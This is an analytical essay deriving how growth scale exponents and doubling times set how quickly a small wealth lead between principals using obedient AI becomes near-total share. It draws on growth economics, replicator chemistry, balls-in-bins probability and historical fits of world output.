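# Time to dominance: how growth exponents and doubling times set the speed at which a small lead becomes near-total share

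## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Time to dominance is how long the larger of two competitors takes to go from a modest lead to owning almost all of their combined wealth. The question comes up in research on advanced AI because, once machines can do most kinds of work, an owner's income depends mainly on the capital and software it already has. The competitors can be people, companies or states. A *principal* is any of these that owns wealth and has AI systems acting on its instructions.

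Suppose one principal owns 110 units of wealth and its rival owns 100, and the rival's wealth grows at 3 percent a year. Their eventual shares depend on how growth rates change with wealth.

If the growth rate falls as a fortune gets larger, the percentage lead shrinks. For example, if two principals start with 110 and 100 units and each adds 3 units a year, they have 200 and 190 after thirty years, and the lead has fallen from 10 percent to about 5. If the growth rate doesn't depend on size and both grow at 3 percent a year, the leader stays 10 percent ahead indefinitely. If the growth rate rises in proportion to size, the leader starts at 3.3 percent against its rival's 3 percent, and both rates climb as the fortunes grow. After twenty years the lead is only 29 percent, but after thirty the leader is eleven times as large as its rival, and a little over three months later it holds 99 percent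 of the total (own arithmetic, here and in the table).

| How growth depends on size | Leader and rival after 20 years | Leader and rival after 30 years | Leader divided by rival after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3 units a year | 170 and 160 | 200 and 190 | 1.05 |
| Both grow at 3 percent | 200 and 182 | 271 and 246 | 1.10 |
| Growth rate proportional to size | 324 and 250 | 11,000 and 1,000 | 11 |

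Countries have tended to grow more slowly as they accumulate capital, and for about 75 years the poorest have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell gives the standard reason in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay he wrote with Dwarkesh Patel. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two did, and a country that has already equipped its workers gains little from more equipment. Full automation would remove this limit, because robots are useful without anyone to hold them. Trammell expects countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each one started with.

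Diminishing returns to capital slow a leading economy more than a leading investor. Two investors in the same market face the same rate of return, and when capital becomes plentiful the return falls for both, so the ratio of their wealth doesn't change. Size also seems unlikely to hurt an investor, because a rich principal can split its money into several small funds unless good opportunities are too few to absorb it. A poor principal has no equivalent way to gain the advantages of size. Among principals with equally good AI, then, the growth rate most plausibly either doesn't depend on wealth or rises with it.

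### Lead ratio, doubling time and scale exponent

The *lead ratio*, R, is the leader's size divided by the rival's, so a ten percent lead is R = 1.1. The leader's *share* of the pair's total is R/(1 + R), which is 52.4 percent when R = 1.1 and 99 percent, the usual threshold for dominance, when R = 99. The same ratio gives a smaller share against several rivals. A leader 99 times as large as each of nine equal rivals holds about 92 percent of the total.

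*Doubling time* is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. At 3 percent a year, a fortune doubles in about 23 years. The *starting doubling time*, D, is the time the leader would take to double if it kept growing at its starting rate. The leader in the example starts at 3.3 percent a year, so D is 21 years. If growth speeds up, the first doubling takes less time than D, about 15 years in the proportional case.

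The *scale exponent*, ε, measures how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power ε, so each doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power ε. The rows of the table correspond to ε = −1, 0 and 1, but values in between are more plausible. With ε = 0.1, doubling in size raises the growth rate by 7 percent (from 3 percent a year to 3.2, say), and with ε = 0.5, by 41 percent.

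Growth with ε above zero is *hyperbolic*, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last. In the proportional case the leader's doublings take 15.2 years, then 7.6, then 3.8, and the infinite series adds up to 30.3 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite value. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit on technology or resources has to bind before that date. Any positive ε produces such a date, but a small ε can put it very far off. With ε = 0.1 and the same starting rate, it is about 300 years away.

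*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when every input doubles. Returns are constant if output also doubles and increasing if it more than doubles. For a principal that reinvests a fixed fraction of its output, returns to scale directly determine ε. If doubling all its machines and robots raises output from 100 to 215 instead of 200, output per unit of capital rises by 7.5 percent, the growth rate rises by the same proportion, and ε is about 0.1.

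*AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests that increasing returns might come from the cost structure of AI. Training a model is expensive but serving one more user is cheap, so average cost falls as a firm grows. This supports concentration in an industry, but it doesn't establish a lasting positive ε. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 a year per user to run, a firm with 10 million users pays $101 per user and a firm with a billion pays $2. Doubling to two billion saves only another 50 cents per user. Once a firm has spread the fixed cost over that many users, further growth barely lowers its average cost, unless it keeps spending on new models.

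Trammell describes a source of increasing returns for investors. Very wealthy investors can pay for better managers and get into private deals closed to everyone else. The largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and those that started larger earned more. The effect could be stronger in AI, since much of the new wealth is in private companies.

A feedback between output and technology could sustain ε above zero in a whole economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data and data lets capital take over more tasks. In the model, accumulating only data or only capital gives finite growth. When both accumulate, they reinforce each other and output becomes unbounded in finite time. The paper also shows that growth is explosive if technology rises as any positive power of output.

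### Why ask, if every AI obeys its owner?

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that act against the people who built them. The researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), defined *intent alignment* as the property that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. Even if every AI had this property, differences between owners in size, thrift and access to technology would still decide who ends up with what, without anyone having to cheat or attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that when growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if every country or company follows the same trajectory.

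Speed matters because people need time to pass laws, decide court cases and hold elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events compressed into a decade, which shortens the Cuban Missile Crisis to 31 hours. They also note that the American drug regulator must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and reportedly kept to that kind of schedule even for COVID vaccines. If a lead takes two centuries to become dominance, governments have time to reform taxes several times. In the proportional example, the leader goes from 11 to 99 times its rival's size in a little over three months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a bill.

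The losing side may not feel poor while this happens. In the example, the rival's wealth rises from 100 to about 1,090 as its share falls from 48 percent to 1 percent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) uses the term *relative disempowerment* for a similar situation, in which people's absolute wealth holds steady or grows but they lose economic influence to AI systems. The arithmetic is the same between principals, and the loss is just as hard to notice because every ordinary measure of prosperity is rising.

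Three ideas in the literature describe the end point. The oldest is Nick Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage* (2014), a lead in technology and other things large enough for the leader "to achieve complete world domination". The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that this depends on the actor's situation, because a technology that could have let an actor conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The term covers any route to that position, including a military one.

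Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a country could reach a near-total share of world output through growth alone, without breaking any international norm. Countries today double their output roughly every 30 years, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large. If AI makes growth hyperbolic, the larger economy's lead grows until it produces more than 99 percent of world output, although Davidson thinks trade and copying could well prevent this.

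*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, focuses on whether a lead is growing or shrinking rather than on its size. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a regime in which feedback between AI capability, its use across the economy and investment keeps widening an early lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The term refers to the leader's capacity for dominance, whatever its intentions.

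### Drifting apart without any advantage of size

Shares can move a long way even when ε is zero. All it takes is a difference in growth rates, and the simplest source of one is that some owners consume their income while others reinvest it. If both principals grow exponentially, the lead ratio also grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between their growth rates. The time to reach a target is therefore

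time = ln(target ratio / first ratio) / gap.

The ratio of the leader's capital to the rival's has to grow ninetyfold to go from 1.1 to 99, and ln 90 is 4.5. Suppose capital earns 5 percent a year, and the leader reinvests 80 percent of its income and the rival 40 percent. They grow at 4 and 2 percent, the gap is 2 points, and dominance takes about 225 years. Trammell expects interest rates in a fully automated world to be many times higher than 5 percent. At 65 percent, the same reinvestment rates give growth of 52 and 26 percent, a gap of 26 points, and the time falls to about 17 years (own arithmetic). Neither principal has changed its behaviour, but the higher return widens the gap between their growth rates.

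The initial lead hardly matters in this calculation. If the thriftier principal starts 10 percent behind instead of 10 percent ahead, it needs 235 years in the slow economy instead of 225. So in the baseline the more patient principal wins, and starting out rich helps only a little. Trammell similarly concludes that inequality would settle at a very high level if taxes, saving rates and returns were equal and there were no shocks to anyone's wealth, but would keep rising if differences in saving or returns persisted. States also differ in how much they save. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian governments might sustain higher savings rates than democracies, and that an industrial boom could then shift power towards them, perhaps decisively.

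This drift also does not depend on explosive growth in the economy as a whole. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), wealth is concentrated because some households earn persistently higher returns than others, a pattern documented among real households. The capital stock in that simulation rises from about 2.9 times yearly output to between 8 and 10 times as the economy automates, but its path stays bounded and converges.

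Shares can also move in a single jump. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that when advanced AI arrives, households receive AI labour according to their wealth at that moment. A parameter λ sets how strongly the allocation depends on wealth. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same amount, and at λ = 1 a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more. Above 1 the richer household gets disproportionately more. If the allocation follows wealth raised to the power λ, then λ = 2 turns a 10 percent lead in wealth into a 21 percent lead in AI labour. In the baseline, a jump of that size would save only about five years out of 225. Going from a ratio of 1.1 to a ratio of 99 in one step would take a λ of roughly 48 (own arithmetic).

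### Wealth, output and software

"Lead" can mean a lead in wealth, in output or in the quality of AI software, and the literature often conflates these. Wealth is the stock of everything a principal owns, wherever it is. Output is a flow, the amount a country or company produces in a year. Software quality is how good the AI systems are, regardless of how many are running or who profits from them.

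A country's share of output can be quite different from its share of wealth. Davidson describes American AI systems directing workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots. The robots count as German output, but the wealth they create could go to Germany or the United States, depending on whether American AI companies compete for the business or one of them has a monopoly, and on whether they later buy the factories.

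A company can have a monopoly on the best AI while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth. Davidson considers one with $1 trillion of physical capital in a world that has about $400 trillion. If its rivals need nine months to catch up in software, its capital has to double every month to overtake theirs by then ($1 trillion doubled nine times is $512 trillion). He would bet against that happening immediately after human-level AI arrives, when he expects capital to double in about a year.

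In Sytsma's model, if two blocs have the same capital per person and use AI equally widely, a twofold lead in technology quality yields about a 1.6-fold lead in output per person, and a 99-fold lead yields about 25-fold (own arithmetic, with his capital share of 0.3). The faster investment responds, the sooner the output lead catches up with the quality lead. A bloc's share of world output also depends on its population, so a bloc with 100 times its rival's output per person but a quarter of its population produces 25 times as much.

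A competitor that catches up in one of these quantities may therefore still trail in the others. Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without narrowing the gaps in deployment and computing infrastructure.

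## Calculating the time from a small lead to a 99 percent share

Suppose two principals have equally good AI, reinvest the same fraction of what they earn, and neither trade with nor copy each other. Size is then the only difference between them, and the wealth W of each follows the same equation:

dW/dt = k × W^(1+ε)

Here ε is the scale exponent, and the constant k covers everything else that affects growth, such as thrift and the quality of the AI. Dividing by W gives a growth rate of k × W^ε. Davidson's Forethought essay applies the ε = 1 case to countries. Other values of ε need only a little more algebra.

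### Deriving the formula

Dividing both sides by W^(1+ε) leaves k alone on the right. The left side is then the rate of change of −W^(−ε)/ε, so W^(−ε) must fall in a straight line:

W(t)^(−ε) = W(0)^(−ε) − εkt

Wealth becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens after 1/(ε × growth rate) years. This is the owner's *time left*. The formula works from any starting day, using the growth rate on that day. In the example with ε = 1, the leader starts at 3.3 percent a year and has 30.3 years left, while the rival starts at 3 percent and has 33.3 years left.

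The lead ratio follows from these two numbers. Since growth rates are proportional to W^ε, the rival's time left divided by the leader's equals R^ε, which at the start is 33.3/30.3 = 1.1. Both times shrink by one year every year. After thirty years the leader has 0.303 years left and the rival has 3.33, a ratio that gives the elevenfold lead from the earlier example.

For the general case, let g be the leader's starting growth rate, which is ln 2 / D, let R₀ be the first lead ratio and let R₁ be the target. The leader begins with 1/(εg) years left and the rival with R₀^ε/(εg). The leader reaches the target after t years if

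(R₀^ε/(εg) − t) / (1/(εg) − t) = R₁^ε

and solving for t gives the time to dominance:

t = [1/(εg)] × (R₁^ε − R₀^ε) / (R₁^ε − 1)

The growth the leader needs on the way comes from the same quantities. Wealth is proportional to time left raised to the power −1/ε, and by the time the leader reaches the target its time left has shrunk by a factor of (R₁^ε − 1)/(R₀^ε − 1). Its wealth has therefore multiplied by

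G = [(R₁^ε − 1) / (R₀^ε − 1)]^(1/ε)

In the example, t is 30.27 years and G is 980. The leader grows from 110 to 107,800 and the rival from 100 to 1,089 (own arithmetic).

As ε approaches zero, the formula reproduces exponential growth, in which the ratio never changes. For small ε, R^ε − 1 is close to ε × ln R, so the time becomes roughly [1/(εg)] × ln(R₁/R₀)/ln R₁. For a lead that goes from 1.1 to 99, this is about 0.98/(εg). Halving ε therefore doubles the time, and at ε = 0 the ratio never reaches 99. The required growth is roughly 48^(1/ε), which also increases without limit as ε shrinks.

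### How long a ten percent lead takes

With R₀ = 1.1 and R₁ = 99, the formulas give these results (own arithmetic):

| Scale exponent ε | Time, in starting doubling times D | Doublings the leader actually completes | Leader's wealth multiplies by | Years if the leader starts at 3.3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 | 115 | 5 × 10³⁴ | 595 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 59 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 298 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 26 | 64 million | 120 |
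| 0.55 | 2.6 | 14 | 17,000 | 55 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 980 | 30 |

If growth starts faster, D is smaller and the times in the last column shrink in proportion. Davidson guesses that D would be one year for physical capital just after human-level AI. In that case, the second column gives the time in years, which ranges from 17 months to 28 years. Estimates of ε come from long-run data on world output, models of automated production and studies of AI research.

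The third and fourth columns show whether a row is physically possible. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If output rose in proportion to energy, capturing all of the sun's energy would allow a billionfold expansion, which is 30 doublings. At ε = 0.1 the leader needs 59 doublings. Whatever the date in the second column, dominance through size alone would need a far larger expansion than the sun could power, unless output per unit of energy also rose enormously.

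A ten percent lead also stays small for most of the period. At ε = 0.55 the leader needs 2.32 starting doubling times to become twice as large as its rival, which is 89 percent of the time it needs to reach a 99 percent share. It is ten times as large at 2.57 and 99 times as large at 2.61. If D is one year, the leader goes from ten times to 99 times its rival's size in 16 days. An observer who saw a lead of 10 percent grow to 40 percent over two years could easily mistake it for ordinary competition.

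Small exponents also have less effect than differences in saving. In the ε = 0.05 row, the leader starts at 3.3 percent a year and the rival at 3.284 percent, and the leader takes almost 600 years to reach a 99 percent share. The earlier pair of savers, who grew at 4 and 2 percent a year with no advantage from size, took 225 years.

### The first lead changes the growth needed more than the date

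Holding ε at 0.55 and changing the first lead gives the following (own arithmetic):

| First lead ratio R₀ | Time, in starting doubling times D | Doublings the leader completes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.62 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2.61 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4 |

A leader three times its rival's size reaches 99 to 1 only 7 percent sooner than one with a ten percent lead. This is because the wait can't exceed the leader's own remaining time, 1/(εg), which doesn't depend on the rival's size. A leader with a modest initial lead uses nearly all of that time before it dominates. Forecasting the date therefore requires good estimates of ε and D but only a rough estimate of the lead.

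In the doublings column, by contrast, halving a small lead adds about 1/ε doublings, which is nearly two at ε = 0.55 and ten at ε = 0.1. If ε = 0.55 and technology or resources allow only ten more doublings, a leader that starts 50 percent ahead just about reaches a 99 percent share, and one that starts 10 percent ahead stops at roughly nine times its rival's size.

### A constant lag and 6.6 doublings

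Both owners move along the same curve, with the rival some distance behind. The *lag*, τ, is how long the rival needs to reach the size the leader has now. It equals the difference between their times left,

τ = (R₀^ε − 1) / (εg)

and since both lose time left at the same speed, the lag never changes. In the example with ε = 1 it is three years at the start and still three years when the leader is 99 times as large. The rival isn't slowing down or falling further behind in time. The leader simply grows more and more in each three-year period.

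The rival today is as large as the leader was τ years ago, so the lead ratio equals the factor by which the leader has grown over the last τ years. A 99 percent share requires a ratio of 99, which is about 2 to the power 6.6, so the leader reaches that share when it has doubled about 6.6 times in the last τ years. In the example, the leader grows from 9.9 to 980 times its original size in the three years before it reaches a 99 percent share.

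The 6.6 rule holds for any two owners who follow the same growth path a fixed time apart, whether or not that path is a power law. To reach a 99 percent share, the leader has to average one doubling every 110 days over a two-year lag, or one every 27 days over a six-month lag (own arithmetic). A 90 percent share, a ratio of 9, takes only 3.2 doublings.

Davidson writes that for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. By the 6.6 rule, if output doubles every two years, a 99 percent share requires a lag of about 13 years, and a shorter lag requires faster growth. He thinks it plausible that, at the limit of technology, cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could both double in weeks. If the shortest possible doubling time were two weeks, a lag of about three months would be enough for a 99 percent share.

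Growth might also jump to a higher rate and stay there. Suppose a new technology lets its owner double every D years, and a rival gets the same technology τ years later. If the two were equal before, and the old growth was slow enough to ignore, the leader is 2^(τ/D) times as large when the rival starts to grow quickly, and the ratio stays fixed after that. With a nine-month head start, a one-year doubling time gives a ratio of 1.7, or a 63 percent share, and a one-month doubling time gives a ratio of 512. To reach a 99 percent share, the leader needs the same 6.6 doublings within the lag, but the new rate has to be fast enough from the start because it won't improve later.

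Davidson's hypothetical company needs monthly doublings for the same reason. In a later note, he writes that the thought experiment would do better to start from the level of AI reached after software has rapidly improved itself, which he thinks makes fast enough doublings more plausible.

### A hundred owners instead of two

Suppose a hundred principals start out equal, except that one is 10 percent larger, and none of them trade. The leader begins with 1.1 percent of the total. To hold 99 percent, it must be 99 times as large as its 99 rivals combined, or 9,801 times as large as each one. At ε = 0.55, the leader must double 21 times, compared with 14 times against a single rival, but the time required is still 2.6 starting doubling times (own arithmetic).

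The extra seven doublings add so little time because they come at the end, when each is extremely short. At 2.611 starting doubling times, the leader is 99 times as large as each rival and so owns exactly half of the total. It reaches 99 percent at 2.622. If D is one year, the leader goes from half to 99 percent in about four days. No physical economy could grow like that, so the main effect of having many rivals is that technology must allow more growth.

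The calculation depends on the rivals staying separate. If the 99 smaller owners traded freely and shared what they learned, they would act as one economy 90 times the leader's size, and the leader's share would shrink. Davidson therefore argues that a single country has to start with more than half of world output if the rest of the world forms a trading bloc.

### Replicators: who survives at each exponent

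Chemists studying the origin of life also arrived at this equation. A *replicator* is a molecule that helps make copies of itself. In the 1970s Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster worked out which of several competing replicators would survive. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) restate their argument in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*. If one molecule is enough to make another, growth is exponential and the more efficient replicator wins. If two molecules have to meet before a third can form, the amount x follows dx/dt = kx², which is the ε = 1 case. Then x becomes infinite at time 1/(k × x(0)), so the replicator with the larger product of efficiency k and starting amount x(0) reaches infinity first. Kamimura and Kaneko call this survival of the first, and the result holds for any exponent above 1 on x and any number of species.

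Schuster notes in *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today* (2013) that unlimited growth, whether hyperbolic or slower, cannot last because it uses up its materials.

The application to wealth comes from von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*. Their "growth order" is 1 + ε. They compare two replicators in a reactor with a steady inflow of raw material, where one is ten times as efficient as the other:

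- At ε = −1 the two coexist in the ratio 10 to 1, whatever their starting amounts.
- At ε = −0.5 they also coexist, but the ratio is 100 to 1.
- At ε = 0 the more efficient one takes over completely, and a low starting amount only delays it.
- At ε = 1 the less efficient one wins if it starts out more than ten times as common.

A small exponent can have a large effect when fortunes differ greatly in size. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry compare deposits that compound at 5 percent for a century with ε = −0.05. One euro grows 87-fold, and a billion euros grow 5.5-fold. They suggest that central banks might use such a rule to slow the growth of large fortunes. With the sign reversed, a fortune a billion times larger than another would grow 2.8 times as fast (own arithmetic). An exponent that takes centuries to separate two nearly equal fortunes can therefore quickly separate a very large fortune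 from a small one.

The replicator results also show how much more efficient a smaller owner must be to overtake a larger one. In the two-owner equation, the owner with the higher starting growth rate eventually wins. A smaller rival therefore overtakes the leader if its efficiency, k, is larger by a factor of more than R₀^ε. Against a ten percent lead, the rival needs 10 percent more efficiency at ε = 1, 5.4 percent more at ε = 0.55 and 1 percent more at ε = 0.1. Since k includes the savings rate, a rival that reinvests 43 percent of its income overcomes the same ten percent lead at ε = 0.55 if the leader reinvests 40 percent (own arithmetic).

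A lead is much harder to undo once it has grown. For ε = 1, *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* (2024) places the boundary between taking over and dying out where the two growth rates are equal, so a replicator twice as efficient as its competitor still dies out if it starts with less than a third of the population. According to the overview *Hypercycle*, this once-for-ever selection could explain why all life shares one genetic code, since a better code that came later could not have spread. In the wealth equation, a newcomer facing a rival 99 times its size needs 99 times the rival's efficiency at ε = 1, 12.5 times at ε = 0.55, and only 1.6 times at ε = 0.1, which a good invention might supply.

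Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, note that almost all the artificial replicators studied in experiments grow more slowly than exponentially. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry describe the first example, a six-letter DNA strand from 1986 that helped assemble copies of itself from two three-letter pieces. Its growth followed a square-root law (ε = −0.5) because finished copies stick to each other and stop working as templates.

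The exponent can also change as a population fills its surroundings. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two molecules that catalyse each other's copying on a grid of a million sites. When copying was slow, the molecules had time to mix, and growth was hyperbolic until the grid was full. When copying was fast, the molecules packed into a cluster that could grow only at its edge, and their number rose with the square of time. That corresponds to ε = −0.5, whereas the same reaction gives ε = 1 when the molecules are well mixed. An economy's exponent might fall in a similar way if it runs short of sites or power, but the formula assumes that ε is constant.

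Karev and Berezovskaya (2018), in *Struggle for Existence*, object that the hyperbolic model departs from ordinary Darwinian selection only when growth rates and populations approach infinity, which is unrealistic. How serious this objection is depends on the exponent. At ε = 1, the leader reaches 99 percent after growing 980-fold, well before anything becomes infinite. At ε = 0.05, it would have to grow by a 35-digit factor, which makes the objection decisive.

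They also model competitors that share one limit on their total population. Each strain has its own growth rate, and all the rates fall towards zero together as the total nears the limit. Suppose two strains start at one unit each, one grows twice as fast as the other, and there is room for 20 units. The faster strain ends at 16 units and the slower at 4, so both survive (own arithmetic). With unlimited room, the faster strain would have taken over.

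The same reasoning applies to the wealth equation. Anything that slows both owners by the same factor delays dominance but doesn't change the number of doublings needed to reach it. If the pair can grow only tenfold, a ten percent lead at ε = 0.55 grows to 40 percent.

### Balls in bins: what chance does to a tiny lead

Real fortunes grow partly by luck, which the smooth equation leaves out. Probability theorists have studied a random version in which two bins start with some balls and new balls arrive one at a time. Each new ball goes into a bin with probability proportional to n^p, where n is the number of balls already in that bin. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher proposed this as a model of competing products, with balls as customers. The exponent p corresponds to 1 + ε.

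If p is below 1, the two bins' shares even out in the long run. If p is exactly 1, the shares settle at a random value. If p is above 1, one bin receives every ball from some point on. Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, gives a general condition for this kind of monopoly. If a bin with j balls attracts new ones at a rate f(j), monopoly is certain when the sum of 1/f(j) over all j is finite, and otherwise it never happens. For f(j) = j^p the sum is finite for every p above 1, so in theory even ε = 0.01 leads to a monopoly. Iyer's model allows more general random intervals between each agent's gains, and one example is the growth of companies' wealth. He remarks that the world's total wealth may have a cap, in which case what happens before the blow-up matters more.

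The proof treats the bins like the two isolated owners by giving each bin its own random clock, so that a bin with n balls waits an average of 1/n^p for the next one. The clocks run independently, yet the balls arrive in the same order as in the original process. When p is above 1, the average waits of a bin with n balls add up to about n^(1−p)/(p−1), which is the owner's time left, 1/(εg), with k = 1. The bin whose waits have the smaller total receives infinitely many balls while the other is still waiting for its next one.

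How safe an early lead is depends on its size relative to the random variation still to come. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves that a bin which starts with 52 percent of a large number of balls will almost certainly never fall back to 51 percent, and that the chance of it doing so shrinks almost exponentially as the starting number rises. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) covers leads small enough for chance to matter. If the two bins hold t balls in total, either bin has a realistic chance of finishing ahead when the leader's excess over half is around the square root of t/(4p − 2). The normal curve gives the probability that the leader finishes ahead.

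By my own arithmetic, with ε = 0.55 and a ten percent lead, the leader wins about 69 percent of the time with 100 balls in total and 94 percent of the time with 1,000. With 10,000 balls, it loses about once in two million tries. A one percent lead with 10,000 balls leaves the outcome about as uncertain as a ten percent lead with 100.

Each ball represents one independent chance gain. A country's wealth comes from millions of mostly separate gains, so chance should hardly ever reverse a ten percent lead between countries. Companies racing towards a few large breakthroughs are closer to the case with 100 balls, so the smooth formula overstates the advantage of whichever company is slightly ahead today.

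If the bins start with only a few balls each, a clear leader can take very long to emerge. Oliveira shows that the probability of the losing bin still holding, say, a third of all the balls falls in proportion to n^(−ε), where n is now the total number of balls. A thousandfold increase in the number of balls makes this probability a thousand times smaller at ε = 1 but only halves it at ε = 0.1. In the smooth formula, too, a small exponent requires enormous growth before the larger owner dominates.

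Economists know this process from the work of W. Brian Arthur, who used it in the 1980s to explain how markets lock in to one of two equally good products. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (Franchini and Balzan, 2022) analyses a version in which each new customer asks three earlier ones what they bought, follows the majority with a fixed probability, and otherwise buys the other product. If customers always follow the majority, one product takes the whole market. If they follow it less than five times in six, the two products end up with equal shares, however large the early lead. If they follow it nine times in ten, the market locks in, but the winner gets only 85 percent. A 99 percent share requires customers to follow the majority 99 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

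## Scale exponents fitted to the history of world output and population

The longest record for estimating ε is human history. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If growth sped up because the economy got larger, comparing growth rates with the size of the economy should give ε.

Researchers estimate the scale exponent ε in one of two ways. Some fit a curve to the size of the population or economy at each date, usually C/(T − t)^a, where T is the date at which size becomes infinite. On this curve the growth rate is a/(T − t), and T − t is proportional to size^(−1/a), so the growth rate is proportional to size^(1/a) and ε = 1/a. Others estimate ε directly by comparing the growth rate in each period with size at the start of the period. Papers that do this often call the exponent B.

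In the curve-fitting method, the exponent depends on the assumed end date, T, which is a weakness. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with T set to 2030, 2040 and 2050. They obtained a = 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which convert to ε = 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

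In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They found a = 0.99, which gives ε = 1.01, and put T at Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. They reasoned that people can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature, whereas a larger population of fruit flies in a bottle only competes harder for food.

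That date has now passed. The formula stayed close to the actual population for three decades, giving 5.7 billion people for mid-1994, when the actual number was about 5.6 billion. For mid-2023 it gives 54 billion, but the actual number was 8.1 billion (own arithmetic).

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line if ε is 1 and reaches zero on the date of infinity. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and extending that line gives a date of 2030. Since 2000 the data have departed from the line.

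From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth, with population doubling about every 1,900 years. From then until about 1700, the growth rate is a constant plus a part proportional to population. The effective exponent therefore rises from near zero to 0.5 at 390 million people and about 0.6 at the 580 million of 1700 (own arithmetic). Around 1700 the yearly increase in population quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A single constant exponent fitted to the whole period therefore averages over values between 0 and 1.

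Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The evidence for this peak is much weaker than that for the slowdown. The prediction comes from a formula that physicists use to keep a curve from crossing zero, and the peak is only 2 percent above the 2023 population.

### Kremer's explanation: more people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for why the population's growth rate would be proportional to its size. In his model, most of history is Malthusian, meaning that population rises until income per person returns to a fixed level near subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer ones. More people also have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea without using it up. Technology therefore improves faster when the population is larger, which makes the population grow faster.

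Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years by comparing the growth rate between successive estimates with the population at the start of each interval. He found an exponent of 1.22 for data up to 1960, and another version gave 1.03.

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) identifies a flaw in Kremer's method. A plague or a good invention changes the size of the population, which changes its growth in every later decade. Kremer's method leaves out this lasting effect and adds a separate random error to each interval. Roodman tested Kremer's method and his own on simulated histories whose true exponent he knew. The estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.14 for Kremer's method and 0.05 for Roodman's.

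Roodman's estimate for population is 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. Some of the gap may arise because Roodman's series runs to 2019 and includes three more decades of falling birth rates.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman prefers output to population because he thinks it better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. His equation for output Y is

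dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the growth equation for an isolated owner, with s in place of k and B in place of ε. The second is loss or gain at a constant rate δ. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a tiny step of a random walk, σ sets the size of the shocks, and the square root makes them larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose this form of randomness because it gives an exact formula for the probability of each observation given the one before it. He then searched for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series most probable.

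He fitted the equation to four versions of the data. The last two columns of the table are own arithmetic from his estimates.

| Data | Exponent B | Median year of infinite output | Growth rate in 2019 under the fit | Years from a 10 percent lead to a 99 percent share if growth starts at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.9% | 64 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 8.5% | 53 |
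| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.4% | 77 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 7.1% | 60 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version, where B is 0.552 with a standard error of 0.049. It leaves out the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than genes. It also leaves out most year-to-year ups and downs since 1950, which tend to reverse themselves and so pull the estimated exponent down.

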